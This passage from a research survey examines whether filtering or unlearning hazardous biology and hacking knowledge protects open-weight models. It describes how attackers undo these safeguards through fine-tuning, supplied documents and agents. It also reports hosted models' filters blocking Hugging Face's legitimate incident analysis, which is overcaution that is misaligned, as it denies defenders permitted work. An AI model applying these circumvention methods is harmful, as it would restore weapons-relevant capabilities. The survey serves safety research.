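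The absolute numbers are less impressive. Fine-tuning a model of 1.03 billion parameters on 2.09 million tokens, 0.01% as many as it was pretrained on, takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations by the rule used above. That is roughly a thousandth of the compute used for the attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi report that every method they tested failed within their attack budget, and that they don't know whether the trend would hold for larger models or for genuinely hazardous knowledge.

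Their results for filtering alone also differ sharply from those of O'Brien and colleagues. After 100,000 tokens of PubMed text, the largest filtered model could predict such text as well as an unfiltered one, whereas the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still resisted fine-tuning after hundreds of millions of tokens. But the two studies measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and common phrases, well before it can answer questions about them. Medicine is also much broader than the biology behind WMDP, and a model can learn a lot that is useful for medicine from the ordinary biology that the filter left in.

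Glarou and Jaggi also measured the probability that the models assigned to the correct answers on medical exam questions, which is closer to what the WMDP tests measure. Suppression kept its advantage over ordinary filtering until the end of a longer attack, but by then it was no better than filtering individual medical words. The 20-fold figure applies to predicting PubMed text, so it isn't evidence of a 20-fold gain in safety.

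It isn't clear how suppression would fare against the kind of rewriting Rosati and colleagues used. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate that worked best for the attacker on each model, which is a fairer test than using the same rate for all of them. But raising the learning rate speeds up changes to all the weights together, while rewriting can speed up some and slow down others. If suppression works partly by leaving the weights in a form that makes the model learn medicine slowly, an attacker might be able to remove that part of the effect with little effort.

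### Blocking the route to relearning

A different approach, preemptive unlearning, tries to slow relearning directly. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for preparing a model before release so that it is hard to teach a forbidden subject, whether or not it ever knew the subject. The model must also remain useful for other work. An attack succeeds only if the model learns the subject without losing most of its other abilities.

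They start from the gradient, the signal that tells training which way to move each weight. For a single small step of fine-tuning, they show that

gain in forbidden ability ≤ η × L × ‖g_S‖ + smaller terms,

where η is the size of the step, L limits how sharply the ability can change as the weights move, and g_S is the part of the attacker's gradient that points in directions relevant to the subject. Ordinary unlearning lowers the ability at the time of release but does nothing to reduce g_S. Two models can therefore give identical answers when their developers release them and still learn the subject at very different speeds. Rosati and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different route.

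Li, Wang and colleagues tested this with facts about invented authors, so that the model would have no earlier knowledge of them. They applied four unlearning methods to a model of about 2 billion parameters, using a few facts about 20 authors, and then fine-tuned it on other facts about the same people. None of the four methods prevented the model from learning. During fine-tuning, the share of the correct text that the model could reproduce rose from a score of 0.032 to 0.257 with RMU, and from 0.112 to 0.326 with another method, NPO.

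The researchers then asked whether a developer could predict which parts of the model an attacker's training would use. They briefly trained a disposable copy on their own sample of facts and recorded which internal units changed most. The same units tended to change when they trained the model on the attacker's facts, with a correlation of 0.62. Blocking updates through the top 10% of them reduced what the model learned by 24%, which is good evidence that they play a part in the learning. But most of the learning still happened, even though the researchers controlled the attacker's training and a real developer would not.

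Their defence, gradient-sealed unlearning, is meant to build a similar block into the weights. Many units in a language model act like gates. When the input to a gate is well below zero, its output stays near zero and hardly changes if the input changes slightly. The training signal passing back through the gate is multiplied by this sensitivity, so almost none of it gets through. The method finds the gates that open most when a copy of the model learns the forbidden subject, then trains the original so that hazardous texts push the inputs to those gates far below zero. At the same time, it trains the model to keep its ordinary abilities.

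In tests of several model families on WMDP and on the invented authors, Li, Wang and colleagues report that their method resisted later fine-tuning better than existing unlearning methods did. Those methods fail quickly, so they are fairly easy to beat. The block also depends on the gates staying closed. An attacker who holds the weights can edit them directly as well as fine-tune them, so the protection will last only if reopening the gates takes more work than teaching the model the subject some other way.

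## Can a model without the knowledge get it from documents, search or reasoning?

An attacker may be able to make up for a model's missing knowledge without training it further. A language model can also use text it receives, which is why Tse and colleagues say that filtering isn't a complete defence. Someone could paste a scientific paper into the prompt, or connect the model to a search engine and let it find the paper. A capable model might also use the ordinary science it still knows to work out the missing knowledge.

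### Documents in the prompt

O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI tested whether the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* could get the knowledge from documents. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts in WMDP's collection of hazardous biology papers. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it. The models answered the questions once from memory and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

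The filtered and unfiltered models all did well with the abstract in the prompt. Other kinds of prompt helped the filtered models less. When the researchers gave the models 16 different biology questions with answers, the filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one on WMDP. The abstracts seem to have helped by supplying the missing facts, not by introducing the models to the subject.

The test was easy by design. A non-expert who can easily answer a question after reading the abstract doesn't need a model to answer it. The results therefore show that filtered models can understand text about the removed subject, but not that they can combine information from many papers or detect contradictions between them.

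Newer models can process far more text at once. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on passages of up to 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI announced in October 2026, can process a million tokens, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. That is enough for about 160 papers of the average length in WMDP's biology collection.

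### Adding a second safeguard

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking to the filtered models. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text, and the resulting models resisted answering the questions correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. The two safeguards complement each other because filtering keeps the knowledge out of the weights, while circuit breaking disrupts the processing of hazardous text from any source. The combination also resisted the 16-question prompts better than filtering alone.

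But no tested defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together, probably because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and lets the model read the abstract normally.

This matters for the argument that removal forces an attacker to find hazardous material. An attacker needs a large collection of hazardous papers to teach a filtered model the subject by fine-tuning, but may need none to undo circuit breaking, since training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid it in an unfiltered model. If the same is true of a filtered model, the attacker needs hazardous text only for the prompt, and one paper might be enough for one question.

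Casper and colleagues say that researchers have yet to develop a safeguard against supplied documents and search tools that also survives tampering. A closed-weight model's ability to use supplied documents can be an advantage, though. EleutherAI's researchers suggest that a company could offer everyone a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. But with open weights, the developer can't control which documents people give the model.

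### Why perfect removal would leave the same gap

A year before *Deep Ignorance*, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) argued in *UnUnlearning* that no method of removal could solve this problem. They used the word "ununlearning" for restoring knowledge through the prompt, whether a developer had removed it or the model had never learned it. Their argument is conceptual, and the paper contains no experiments.

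"UnUnlearning" divides knowledge into basic facts, called axioms, and ideas built from them, called theorems. In its example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a cat that is also big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. If a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model, the model still has the concept of a cat, and it still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras. Anyone can then restore the missing concept by telling the model that a tiger is a big, striped cat.

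In symbols, the worry is that

M̂(p + x) ≈ M(x),

where M is the original model, M̂ is the model after removal, x is a question about the removed subject and p is text that the attacker adds. With the right p, the model answers as if nobody had removed anything.

Shumailov and colleagues point out that the best any unlearning method could achieve is a model that never saw a word about tigers, and that this model would fail in the same way. Their argument therefore applies to filtering as much as to unlearning. But it doesn't show how hard it is to write the description p. Describing a tiger takes three words, whereas a laboratory method might need a long document that only a specialist could write or recognise as correct.

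They conclude that developers also have to filter a model's inputs and outputs, which works only while the developer controls the system. They also consider teaching the model that certain knowledge is off limits, but see several problems. The developer would have to foresee each harmful use, and an attacker could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. A refusal might also help the attacker by revealing which information is dangerous.

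### Search and AI agents

An attacker who doesn't have the right document can have the model search for it. In a footnote to their 2025 paper, O'Brien and colleagues used the marginal-risk argument to play down this risk for filtered models. They wrote that if a search tool can find the hazardous information, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model is likely to add little.

In a University of Oxford (2025) news release, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. This claim was stronger than those in the paper, which reported that the model could use hazardous information in its prompt.

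In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead authors, wrote that he was somewhat worried his work had given a "too rosy" picture of filtering, and that the paper should have put more weight on how filtering fails for open-weight models. He thought he had relied too much on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025, when models offered no obvious help to an attacker who already had search tools or the relevant data. A year later, although he could program well himself, he was getting a great deal of help from AI agents that ran his experiments around the clock.

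The 2025 footnote treated the model as a way to look up information. An agent can also read what it finds, write and run programs, detect errors and try again. It may save weeks of work even for someone who already has every document, so the availability of the documents no longer shows that the model adds little.

O'Brien's experience is weaker evidence about filtered models, which are meant to lack the knowledge an attacker needs. He is a skilled person who got help with software work from agents running on Claude, a model with extensive knowledge of programming. An agent that knew nothing about programming and had to look everything up would presumably have helped him less.

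Nobody seems to have measured how much knowing a subject helps a model that can also search for information about it. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers in their field on the web, and think the same may be true of models. A virologist, for example, knows which terms to search for and which papers to distrust. But Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test that gave large models with and without knowledge of a subject a search tool and compared them on complex real-world tasks. Such a test would show more about the value of filtering than another closed-book exam. OpenAI's gpt-oss study included a rival model that could search the web, but there was no filtered version of that model to compare it with.

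### Working out what was removed

The most far-reaching objection is that a capable model could reconstruct the removed knowledge by reasoning, without any document. Hazardous biology builds on ordinary biology, and hacking on ordinary programming, so a developer that leaves the general science in the model also leaves most of what the model would need to derive the rest.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) uses Spider-Man to illustrate the problem. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of him and retrain an image model from scratch. The new model might still draw something very similar to him, because it has seen people in costumes and can generalise. Removing everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would probably work, but it would ruin the model for other purposes.

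Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) provide the best direct evidence that models can piece together censored facts, in *Connecting the Dots*. In one experiment, they invented names such as "City 50337" for five real cities and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these and other cities. The training data included about 5,000 examples for each hidden city. None gave the city's real name or involved a known city within 2,000 kilometres of it. The model could then identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about the country and its food. It did this without writing out any reasoning and with none of the examples in the prompt.

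However, GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and only had to infer that the new name referred to it. A filtered model would have to reconstruct something it had never encountered. Another of the five tasks comes closer to that. The researchers trained a model on the inputs and outputs of unnamed mathematical functions, and it could often write down the rule, for example "divide by three and round down". It failed to learn some functions, and Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complex structures. They leave open whether the ability matters in practice.

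*Deep Ignorance* provides evidence that small models can't reconstruct the missing knowledge from general science. The strongly filtered model still had a lot of general science in its training data, yet it did no better than guessing when the answer options were hidden. But the test didn't let the models work through the problem before answering, so the result may not hold for a leading model from 2026, which can reason at length first.

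Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can give durable protection, while filtering out a niche topic does not. This would make sense if models rebuild missing knowledge from neighbouring subjects, though a model might also simply relearn a small topic quickly.

### Biology and programming

The objection is probably stronger for hacking than for biology. Many facts in biology are results that somebody had to observe. A model may be able to infer from general principles which mutations are likely when a virus adapts to cell culture, but it often can't determine which ones occur without a laboratory. In programming, most of the information a model needs is in the code itself. A model that is good at analyzing code can look for a flaw there, then run a test to check its answer within seconds.

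Kimi K3.1 Pro is some evidence for this. Moonshot said it removed cyber-related data from the training text and the practice environments used in later training, while keeping general coding skills. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, The Indian Express reported. Removal roughly doubled the failure rate, but the model still did better than its predecessor.

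This fits the idea that general programming skill supplies much of what hacking requires. It doesn't prove that the model derived the missing knowledge, because some hacking material may have passed through the filter. The figures come from Moonshot, and nobody had independently verified them.

### Why the objection grows with capability

A more capable model has more general knowledge and can reason reliably through more steps. It can also take in more documents and use search tools better. These improvements make a model more useful for legitimate work, so developers have good reason to pursue them. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks on which Treutlein and colleagues compared them.

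One finding seems to suggest the opposite. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in the larger models.

The two results are compatible. A larger model learns more from hazardous texts, so it also loses more when a developer removes them. The filtered version may still improve in absolute terms as models grow, as K3.1 Pro did over its predecessor. Models of 1.8 billion parameters are far too small to show what a leading model could work out with documents, tools and time to reason. Rathi and Radford say filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information, where the capability users can access is what matters. They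 still consider it the safer option for now, because safeguards added after pretraining aren't robust.

### What removal still buys

Even if the objection is right, removing the knowledge makes an attack harder. Someone with an unfiltered model that doesn't refuse can just ask it. With a filtered model, they have to find the right documents or set up tools to find them, and they may have to undo a second safeguard. They also have to judge whether the answer is sound, and the model is less help with this because it lacks the background to detect a bad source.

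Small losses in accuracy can add up over a long task. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If a model that knows the subject gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the task about 60% of the time. If a filtered model working from documents gets each step right 85% of the time, it completes the task only about 20% of the time. But if later models reach 99% and 97% per step, they succeed about 90% and 74% of the time respectively, so the knowledge gap still matters, but much less.

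The numbers are invented, and a real attacker could check some steps and repeat them. But they show how removal might work well for one generation of models and much less well for the next. O'Brien also thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve. He wants developers to invest now in ways to stop an open-weight model from reasoning about hazardous material in its prompt. How long filtering remains useful depends on how quickly models learn to make up for missing knowledge, and in biology nobody has yet measured that in a model near the frontier.

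## Can hazardous knowledge be separated from useful knowledge?

Filtering out dangerous virology also removes some virology that vaccine researchers need. The amount of useful knowledge lost this way depends on the subject.

Removing hazardous knowledge sacrifices the least useful knowledge when hazardous texts are rare and easy to recognise. A developer can drop a few thousand specialist papers from a collection of many millions of documents and leave the model with almost as much to learn from. More useful knowledge is lost when the same texts also teach ordinary medicine or chemistry. The loss is greatest when the hazard is a skill. Dropping a few documents removes a fact that appears only in them, but a model can learn to find errors in code from any number of harmless programs.

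### Choosing a threshold

A typical filter gives each document a score for how hazardous it looks, and the developer chooses the score above which to drop documents. Suppose a collection of 100,000 documents includes 100 hazardous ones, and the developer tries two thresholds:

| Threshold | Hazardous documents missed | Useful documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 900 |

Lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.5 removes 25 more hazardous documents and 850 more useful ones, or 34 useful documents for each hazardous one. This is worthwhile only if one hazardous document does more harm than 34 useful ones do good. A company building a customer-service chatbot might be more willing to accept that loss than one building a research assistant for biologists.

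Rare material is also hard to filter without losing harmless documents. At the lower threshold in the example, the filter wrongly drops fewer than 1% of the harmless documents, but these so outnumber the hazardous ones that they make up about nine in ten of the documents dropped. Most of them are on neighbouring subjects, since a classifier is far more likely to mistake a vaccine paper for a weapons paper than it is to mistake a poem for one.

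In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) saw the same trade-off in real text. They trained models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology. A weak filter dropped only the articles classified as biology, and a strict one also dropped those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The strict filter kept more biology out of the model but disproportionately damaged its knowledge of those neighbouring subjects.

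Larger models may need more accurate filters. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, the planting of harmful texts in a training set, which found that the number of planted texts needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If hazardous knowledge works the same way, a filter that misses 5% of the hazardous texts in a much larger training set could leave enough for a model to learn from.

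### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to filter information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. The researchers had no labelled examples of hazardous documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some by answering WMDP questions, along with harmless ones on ordinary chemistry and biology. They then compared six kinds of classifier, from a list of hazardous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions.

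Claude scored highest on these artificial documents, at 0.96 on a measure that penalizes both missed documents and false alarms. A much smaller language model, fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.94. Claude would have been too expensive to run on the whole training set, so the researchers used the small model. They also had Claude check the documents that the small model flagged. This two-step filter failed on real pretraining data, and the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter. Chen and colleagues suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that harm is hard to define in a prompt.

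With the small classifier alone, they pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether the filter had been on. They kept the number of training examples equal by drawing the filtered set from a larger pool. At the threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing earns 25%, the filter removed

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of what the model scored above chance. Scores on general knowledge, code, prose and school-level science didn't fall significantly. Mathematics results varied more from one threshold to another. When the researchers filtered too aggressively, the main damage was to ordinary chemistry and biology, as one would expect from the overlap.

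The result suggests that hazardous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge, but the effect was small. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose, and the filtered model kept two-thirds of that margin. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's filtered models lost more hazardous knowledge, also with little change in their general scores. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge, though this is less urgent for a company that keeps its weights private.

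### What Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of text. Protein language models learn to predict missing amino acids in the chains that make up proteins. Genomic models do the same with DNA. Researchers use these models to design proteins or estimate what a mutation will do, and developers typically release the weights.

Public databases record which organism each sequence came from, so developers of genomic models can use these labels to exclude viruses, without needing a classifier to judge whether a passage is dangerous. The developers of Evo 2, a genomic model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*, they did so for safety reasons and found that the model then performed poorly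 on proteins from viruses that infect humans. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) describes the worry that somebody could use a genomic model to generate the genome of such a virus.

Evo 2's developers preserved a useful application by choosing which viruses to exclude from the training data according to the hosts they infect. They kept viruses that infect bacteria, and researchers have since used the model to help design new ones that work in the laboratory. These viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics.

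ESM3's developers left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for the version of the protein model they released openly. They reported that this version was much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse for other proteins. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that only 1.4% of notable biological models other than language models had safeguards of any kind.

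Neither developer's results show how long the exclusion would last once other people had the weights. Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025), in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, report that Evo 2's filtering is not enough on its own. In their tests, some of the excluded knowledge was easy to restore, and some still seemed to be in the model despite the filtering.

### The protein-model study

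It was hard to tell how much Evo 2's filter had achieved, because nobody had an unfiltered copy to compare it with. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, published in October 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere, made that comparison for protein models. The researchers trained ESM-2-type models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. They trained some on the full data and others on data passed through one of four filters. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and any close relatives.

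The researchers tested the models on three tasks: filling in missing amino acids, ranking mutations by their effect, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. After filtering, at least the larger models did worse on all three for viral proteins. For other proteins, the error in filling in amino acids hardly changed, and the two largest models became slightly better at predicting contacts.

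The clearest evidence of separation comes from what the models gained as they grew. The researchers measured mutation ranking by its correlation with laboratory results, where 1 is a perfect match. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation rose by these amounts:

| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| All viral proteins removed | 0.071 | 0.231 |

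The filtered models got almost the full benefit of scale on ordinary proteins but about a third of it on viral ones. Broader filters increased error on viral proteins more than narrow ones did, with diminishing returns. In the 650-million-parameter models, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but caused only 1.6 times as much extra error on viral proteins.

Most of the average loss came from one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best. For most other families, the effect on mutation ranking was small or too uncertain to judge, so removing viral proteins doesn't mean that a model is left with equally little knowledge of every virus.

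When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had removed, the models regained almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case, in the 3-billion-parameter model, took 12 to 20 hours on one advanced chip and cost between $47 and $79. By the rule for training computation used earlier, this took less than half a percent of the computation used for pretraining. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models, but the study provides no evidence at that scale.

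An attacker on *Deep Ignorance*'s models would also need to find and judge suitable texts. By contrast, most of the relevant sequences here are in public databases, and the labels that make them easy to filter also make them easy to find. However, the researchers' models needed data from a particular viral family to perform well on that family, and did not readily carry the ability over from other families. Controlling access to data might therefore work, though it is too late for sequences already published.

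The exact figures call for caution because the researchers trained each model only once, used one design, and stopped at less than a third of the original ESM-2 models' training steps. ESM-2 is also relatively weak on viral proteins compared with other protein models. A model that ranks mutations well is still far from a weapon, and the researchers say that no benchmark yet connects scores like these to the ability to do harm.

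### Hacking, programming and defence

Nobody labels computer code as hazardous the way proteins are labeled as viral in databases, and often the label would make no sense. For example, a program might copy a user's text into a fixed amount of memory without checking its length. Programmers need to know about this mistake to avoid it, defenders look for it to fix it, and attackers look for it to break in. All three may learn about it from the same document, such as the notes to a security update, which explain the flaw and how the new version fixes it.

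In the earlier example, moving the threshold exchanged one kind of error for another, but it can't help with a document that is both hazardous and useful. A developer could still remove texts that are useful almost only to attackers, such as guides to hiding malicious software from virus scanners. But professional testers also write working attacks, to show a client that a flaw is serious. The model would also keep its general skill at analysing code. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its score on a hacking test after the company removed cyber-related data.

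Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) concede in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that perhaps no method can cleanly separate an unwanted ability from a wanted one when the two overlap substantially.

### What defenders lose

Safeguards against misuse can also obstruct defenders, as Hugging Face found in July 2026 when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The company wanted AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried leading closed-weight models, which Fortune (2026) later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the work involved submitting large volumes of real attack commands, and the services hosting the models blocked it.

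Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, and ran it on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of days, and that none of the stolen credentials in the log left its systems. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two security teams made contact. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises other security teams to try their chosen model on real malicious files before an emergency.

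Hugging Face's complaint was about refusals and filters on hosted models, though the company says it isn't arguing against having them. A model without hacking knowledge would not have refused to analyze the log, but its analysis might have been much worse. A hosting company can also relax refusals for a security team it has checked, while a developer that has removed hazardous knowledge from its only model has no version with that knowledge to offer.

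### Knowledge in removable parts

If a developer could store hazardous knowledge in one part of a network, it could keep the whole model for vetted users and publish a version without that part. Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, developed a pretraining method intended to do this. The researchers reserve a small part of the network for hazardous knowledge, and texts labelled as hazardous update only that part. They switch it off when training on texts labelled as safe, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

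The method's main attraction is that it can also remove much of what a model learns from documents the classifier misses. Once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise, unlabelled texts on the same subject tend to update it too. The researchers measured this by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed the reserved part, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

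In the Wikipedia experiment, the method kept out more biology than the strict filter and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects. Undoing the removal took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for the strict filter, compared with 13 million for RMU. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, because models of this size know too little for a test such as WMDP.

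Roland and colleagues, from AE Studio and Anthropic, used larger models, of up to 5 billion parameters. They added a separate module for each sensitive subject, using virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as examples. One training run can then produce versions of a model with any combination of modules, whereas filtering the training data would require a new run for each version. At every size, the versions with modules removed closely matched models trained on filtered data.

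The modules did better than filtering when the labels were poor. With only half the training data labelled, an 800-million-parameter model without its modules predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a filtered model. The cybersecurity results are weak evidence about hacking ability, because the module learned from research papers, the ordinary code stayed in the main network, and nobody tested whether the model could find or exploit a flaw.

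Both methods require pretraining from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead start from finished models, including Qwen3.5 (35 billion parameters) and Gemma 4 (26 billion). These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token. They add eight experts to every layer, copying the existing experts whose use increases most on hazardous text compared with general text. Further training moves the hazardous knowledge into the new experts, which the developer removes before release. A light round of RMU then suppresses the hazardous knowledge that remains.

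The table gives WMDP accuracy for the original model, the public version, and the public version after the developer gave it another 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction training. The last column gives accuracy for models that had only RMU before the same training.

| Model and subject | Original | Public version | Public version, more training | RMU alone, more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
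| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 29.6% | 55.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 33.6% | 41.3% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.2% | 27.3% | 40.6% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 26.3% | 29.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 29.4% | 34.0% | 35.7% |

General performance fell moderately. Qwen3.5's MMLU score dropped from 82.4% to 77.2% after biology removal and to 80.7% after cybersecurity removal. Biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the decline after biology removal across the three models, so the losses were again mainly in subjects related to the removed one. None of the general tests involved writing code, so it is unclear whether removing cybersecurity knowledge made the models worse at programming.

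Removing the experts also explains only part of the drop in scores. On Intern-S2, it lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%. A round of RMU, a method that fine-tuning has repeatedly undone, then lowered it to 29.6%.

The training results make the removal look more durable than it is. Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back before the additional training and took them out again afterwards, so hazardous knowledge that returned during training could collect in experts that the public never receives. This helps a developer who wants to improve a model before publishing it. But someone who downloads the public version has no such experts to discard, and whatever they teach the model stays in it, so the comparison doesn't show how well the model would resist an attacker.

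## What developers of open-weight models have done

Few developers have announced that they removed hazardous knowledge from an open-weight language model. OpenAI filtered biosecurity texts out of the data for gpt-oss in 2025, and the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3 were trained without viral sequences. In October and November 2026, the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Tencent said they had trained their newest models without hacking material. Meta, Google and DeepSeek had mostly relied on safety training and tests of how dangerous their models were.

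A company may filter its training data in response to regulators, customers or bad press, without accepting the case for removing hazardous knowledge. Readers may not be able to tell from its announcement how well the filter works.

### Meta, Google and DeepSeek

Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 explained why the company filtered the pretraining data very little, beyond excluding some websites with a lot of personal information about private individuals. Meta wanted the model to be usable for many tasks, including detecting hate speech, and thought a model that had seen such material would need fewer examples in safety training. Light filtering is a reasonable way to build a chatbot that refuses well, but it works badly once someone removes the refusals.

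For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta filtered out websites likely to contain unsafe content, adult material or large amounts of personal information. Such a filter would presumably let through a virology paper on a journal's website. Meta instead addressed weapons by comparing people who planned a fictitious chemical or biological attack using Llama 3 and the internet with people who had only the internet. It found no significant benefit from the model. When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it had used data filtering as a safeguard but did not say which topics it filtered.

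Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, is close to the marginal-risk view. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack. It also promised not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out such an attack, unless it could reduce the risk to a moderate level. Removing hazardous knowledge would be one way to reduce the risk, but the framework doesn't require it.

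Google took a similar approach with Gemma, its family of open-weight models. The documentation for Gemma 3, released in March 2025, describes filters for child sexual abuse material and for certain personal and sensitive data. Google also tested the models with multiple-choice questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, and reported that they had little knowledge of them. Filtering out weapons-related data is meant to produce this result, but Google didn't attribute the result to filtering. Low scores alone aren't evidence that knowledge was removed, because small models tend to have less knowledge of every subject.

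DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with a technical report that contained no safety evaluation. It added one to the revised version published in *Nature* that September, rating the model's own safety as moderate and finding that a separate risk-control system improved it. DeepSeek also acknowledged that further fine-tuning could undermine the protections in a public model. It therefore accepted a central premise of the argument for removal, but anyone running the model privately can leave out the risk-control system it proposed as a safeguard.

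In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg. The hackers might have managed with another model, so the attacks don't show how much DeepSeek's model helped. At a conference in Wuzhen in early November, a DeepSeek researcher said the company was exploring whether to restrict some of its models' capabilities, according to Alex Colville, an analyst who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI.

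### The official tests of Kimi K3

Outside testing of Kimi K3 was unusually thorough for an open-weight model. The British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested the model's hacking ability and published their results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One of their tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets in turning each into a working attack. An early stage is crashing the program, and the last is *arbitrary code execution*, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

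K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest cyber capabilities. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was the simulated attack on a company network described earlier, in which K3 averaged 17 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. Four closed-weight models had already completed the whole attack, the best of them in six or seven of ten attempts. K3 completed it once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

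The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users still face, while K3's safeguards blocked none of the attacks. The difference in how useful the models would be to a criminal is therefore smaller than the difference in their scores.

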